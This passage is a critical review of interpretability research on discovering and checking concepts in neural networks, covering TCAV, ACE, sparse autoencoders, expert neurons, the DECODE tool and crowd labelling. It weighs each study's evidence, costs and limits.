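Taparia and colleagues conclude that RLPO finds concepts people cannot think of. Their survey tested whether people recognised concepts, not whether they could propose them, but someone who rejects a concept on sight would probably not have suggested it. It is harder to tell whether the rejected concepts were discoveries or mistakes, since people would reject both. The evidence that they were discoveries is their high TCAV scores, but the generator had been trained to produce concepts with high scores.

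In a separate study, 19 machine learning engineers chose the concepts they thought relevant to recognising a zebra. All of them picked "stripes", and some picked "mud". Most missed a concept generated from the prompt "running", even though its images showed trees and matched the background of the photos. After seeing where each concept appeared in a photo, 18 engineers agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network, and 16 agreed that it gave them new insights. These are the engineers' opinions, and nobody tested whether they could now predict what the network would do.

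The paper also gives a proof that generated concepts cover at least as much of what a network has learned as people's concepts do. But the proof assumes most of its conclusion, because it assumes that the generator can produce every concept people can think of.

Automatic methods miss some concepts too. ACE can find only what recurs in segments of photos. If a photo is funny because a small dog seems to be taking a large man for a walk, the dog, the lead and the man may each look ordinary in its own segment. An SAE works on the activations for the whole input, so it could in principle find such a concept. But Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an SAE with too few latents must either leave some concepts out or combine several in one latent.

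### Whether a concept matches what someone means by it

Zhang and Wang's ideal is a dictionary in which concepts and latents match one to one. This requires choosing how detailed the list of concepts should be. Suppose an SAE has one latent for slapstick and another for satire. The SAE has split a concept in two if the list contains only "funny", but it meets the ideal if the list contains "slapstick" and "satire" instead. Which list is right depends on what people want to know, so the activations alone can't determine it.

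A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it directly. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) did this for everyday words. To find "cat" in a language model, they took 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things, all written by another language model. They then tested each neuron as a cat detector and called it an expert if the area under its precision–recall curve was above 0.5.

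The similarity of two concepts is the number of neurons that are experts on both, divided by the number that are experts on either. If "cat" has 100 experts, "dog" has 120 and they share 60, the similarity is 60/160, or 0.375.

The researchers compared these similarities with crowd workers' judgements of 1,000 pairs of words. The rank correlation was 0.70 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.79 for one with 12 billion, close to the 0.84 between people. Similarities based on the models' word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, had a correlation of only 0.25. A later version of the work, *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), reports that the expert neurons matched human judgements significantly better than SAE latents did.

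The comparison favoured the expert neurons, because the researchers chose them for the concepts being tested, while an SAE learns its latents without labels such as "cat" or "dog". The result is a good reason to search directly for a known concept. It is weaker evidence that people's labels work better than automatic discovery, because people supplied only the words and the similarity judgements, and a language model wrote all the examples.

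It also concerns shared meanings. People use "cat" in much the same way, but experts on "funny" would reflect how the model that wrote the sentences uses the word. Someone who uses "funny" to mean satirical would have to supply their own examples. Balog and colleagues' film comparisons would allow a fair test for individuals. Researchers could use half of each rater's comparisons to fit a CAV and pick the best-matching SAE latent, then see which better predicts the other half.

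### Whether the model uses the concept

Taparia and colleagues also tried replacing the TCAV score with other feedback. In one version, eight computer science students rated the generated images as the program ran, and the program used their average rating as the reward. In another, GPT-4o scored how well each group of images explained the class. Both kinds of feedback could show whether the images were related to zebras, but not which concepts influenced the output of the network under study.

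This result follows from the set-up, because the students and GPT-4o saw only images and would presumably have given the same feedback about any network that recognises zebras. The paper reports a verdict for each method but does not measure how far the concepts differed. Still, the same reasoning applies to every method in which people judge only the meaning of a concept, whether a person proposed the concept or a program found it.

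A TCAV score is a limited answer as well, since it shows only how often a concept pushes a prediction up. Kumar and Ahuja ask for more. They want a reader to be able to work out the model's outputs from the concepts and their importances:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is how strongly concept k is present in the input, αᵢₖ is its importance for class i, and ŷᵢ is the resulting score for that class. Suppose a photo contains "stripes" with a strength of 2 and "grass" with a strength of 1, and their importances for "zebra" are 1.5 and 0.5. The explanation's score for "zebra" is then 3.5. If the network's own score is 5, the concepts leave 1.5 unexplained. An explanation is faithful if this gap is small for every class.

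Earlier tests were easier to pass. ACE's developers removed the most important segments from a photo and checked whether the network then misclassified it. Kumar and Ahuja object that a photo with grey holes is unlike anything the network has learned from, so its output may not show what it normally relies on. ICE's developers rebuilt the network's activations from the concepts and ran them through the rest of the network. This test doesn't use the importance values shown to readers, so it gave a perfect score even after Kumar and Ahuja replaced those values with random numbers.

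Under the new measure, random importances reduced the rank correlation between the explained and real outputs from 1.00 to 0.13. The top class was still right 97.5% of the time, so checking only the top class isn't enough. Kumar and Ahuja compared existing discovery methods this way and found that many that produced visually convincing concepts were not faithful.

The measure covers only a network's last layer and doesn't assess whether people can understand an explanation. An explanation could get a perfect score by using the network's own weights for "zebra" as its only zebra concept, even though a reader would learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation's faithfulness separately from how people judge it.

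Similarly, an SAE that is easier to understand is not necessarily more useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared how interpretable the latents of 90 SAEs were with how well researchers could use the SAEs to steer a language model, which means changing its output by altering its activations. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.07, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was better for steering only about half the time.

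### Faulty latents and faulty descriptions

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that amplifying an SAE latent described as "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" made the model's text gloomy whatever the tone of the input. But the paper also reports many latents in the same SAE whose descriptions matched neither the short texts that activated them nor the effect of amplifying them.

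Average scores can hide such failures. Zhang and Wang measured a latent's dominance, its share of all the latent activation for an input:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i for input x. They studied hundreds of SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 latents. In the median SAE, the ten latents that were active most often accounted for 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs they accounted for over 30%. The most dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

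Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents. Ten of them account for 30% of the total activation and have an interpretability score of 0.5, and the others score 0.9. The plain average is 0.896, but the average weighted by activation is 0.78. Someone who uses the SAE to explain particular outputs will often encounter the ten low-scoring latents. The judges in this study were language models, so it doesn't show whether people would also find the dominant latents harder to understand.

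*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that people use to judge why automatic descriptions fail. Three language models had each described all 16,384 latents of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three researchers with experience of SAEs used the tool for about two hours each. They first compared similar latents to see whether any two split one concept arbitrarily. Then they judged whether the descriptions fitted the activating texts. When a description did not fit, they decided whether it had missed a pattern in the wording or the context, or whether there was no pattern to find.

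The first step revealed a fault that rating each description separately could not. One latent responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own latent. Both descriptions were accurate, but the boundary between the latents made no sense as a division between concepts.

Each expert gave a final diagnosis by hand to only 85 to 106 latents, and a classifier trained on that expert's labels diagnosed the rest. To check the results, one of the tool's developers labelled 233 latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five possible diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

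| Source of the diagnoses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, hand labels and classifier together | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' own judgements were much better than the automatic scores, but most of that advantage disappeared when the classifier extended those judgements to other latents. The automatic scores were especially poor at identifying latents with no pattern. They identified 10% of these and rated 58% as well explained, while the experts and their classifiers identified between 67% and 87%.

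Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgements because three experts scored 0.62 together and about 0.40 separately. But their combined labels scored no better than one expert's hand labels. The 233 latents were those that at least one expert had labelled by hand, so combining the experts mostly replaced the classifier's labels with human ones. That replacement produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions. Voting produced a net gain of only nine, because more than one expert had labelled only 33 of the latents.

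In all three sessions, about half of the latents (45–51%) were classified as well explained and 43–46% as having no pattern. These figures depend almost entirely on the classifiers, so they are less reliable than the agreement between sessions suggests, although the 233 latents were probably harder to classify than most. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, and the experts differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a latent well explained. Having a pattern is therefore partly a matter of degree, as being funny is.

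### Costs and ways of sharing the work

Finding candidate concepts automatically takes little human effort, but checking them takes a lot. The experts who used DECODE needed 45 to 56 seconds to judge whether the descriptions of one latent fitted. At that rate, one person would need more than 200 hours to check all 16,384 latents. Users of Agile Modeling spent about 24 minutes labelling photos for a single concept. Someone who wants to find a particular concept in a model, such as "healthy food", will therefore usually do better to start with labels, while someone who doesn't know what to look for has to spend the time checking candidates.

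Researchers can reduce the effort of eliciting concepts by using the model to select what people look at. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, first used a standard method to highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's prediction. Crowd workers then drew boxes around the highlighted things and named them and their properties, such as "cross" and "orange". A program merged similar words and calculated how strongly each concept was associated with each predicted class.

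To test the method, Balayn and colleagues trained networks on photos with planted clues. In one set, photos of one gender carried a date, and photos of the other carried a date and a time. The method correctly ranked "hour" and "minute" at the top, with an association of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found the method's concepts more informative than ACE's, which often seemed to be just colours. One ACE group contained grey water, a grey fin and a grey belly, and could have represented "grey" or "shark".

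The researchers themselves did all the labelling for these tests and decided what ACE's groups showed, so the comparison may favour their method. It still suggests another explanation for the 99% result in ACE's own intruder task. If the segments in a cluster share a colour, people can spot an intruder of a different colour without knowing what the cluster represents.

Crowd workers appeared to do less well. For a network that recognised three kinds of sea creature and fish, 48% of the detailed concepts from the crowd's labels matched the researchers' own, and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. Many mismatches were differences in wording. The researchers had written "shellfish" where workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp", and some workers were more precise, writing "dorsal fin" instead of "fin". The merging program also made mistakes, such as grouping a lobster's antenna with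 network equipment. Merging would be riskier with subjective concepts, because a program that treats "silly", "witty" and "funny" as synonyms would erase distinctions that people had made deliberately.

About 300 images were enough for stable results. Three people labelled each image, and workers took 28 minutes on average for ten images, for a total of 42 hours of work for one network. Unlike a CAV, the resulting table can be queried for any concept the workers named, including combinations such as "stripe and no flashing light".

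People can also test concepts after a program has found them. In *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight experts used a tool that shows which SAE latents contributed to a decision by CLIP and lets users turn those latents up or down. All eight began to test hypotheses by changing the latents instead of only inspecting them. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded, rather than on whether the explanation sounded plausible. This is interview evidence from a small group, and it doesn't show that the experts reached better conclusions. But unlike the students in the RLPO study, the experts could see how a concept affects the model as well as what it seems to mean.

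### Where the field stood in late 2026

By late 2026, some researchers doubted that they needed a separate step to discover concepts in language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. If that is right, researchers can take their units directly from the model, although someone still has to name and check them.

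The 90% is Cammarata's own estimate, and it depends on how broadly one defines a job. A neuron that responds to kings, crowns and palaces has one job if "royalty" counts as a single concept and three if it doesn't. Three experts with the same tool and instructions agreed only moderately on whether latents were well explained, so other judges might give a noticeably different percentage. Several raters could test the estimate by independently naming the jobs of the same random sample of neurons.

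Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explained that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. The company already bases some of its production monitors on such translations, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Raters' approval of the translations would add little to this argument from practical use, because a reader can tell whether a translation makes sense but not whether it matches the activations.

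The forum post *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* used a translation tool of this kind to describe SAE latents. Anthropic had warned that such tools read a single layer and miss information that isn't there, so the author expected good descriptions only for latents from the layer the tool was trained on. The tool also produced coherent descriptions for latents from another layer of Gemma 3 27B, and the author does not know why. The descriptions were coherent in the author's own judgement, and a coherent description can still be wrong.
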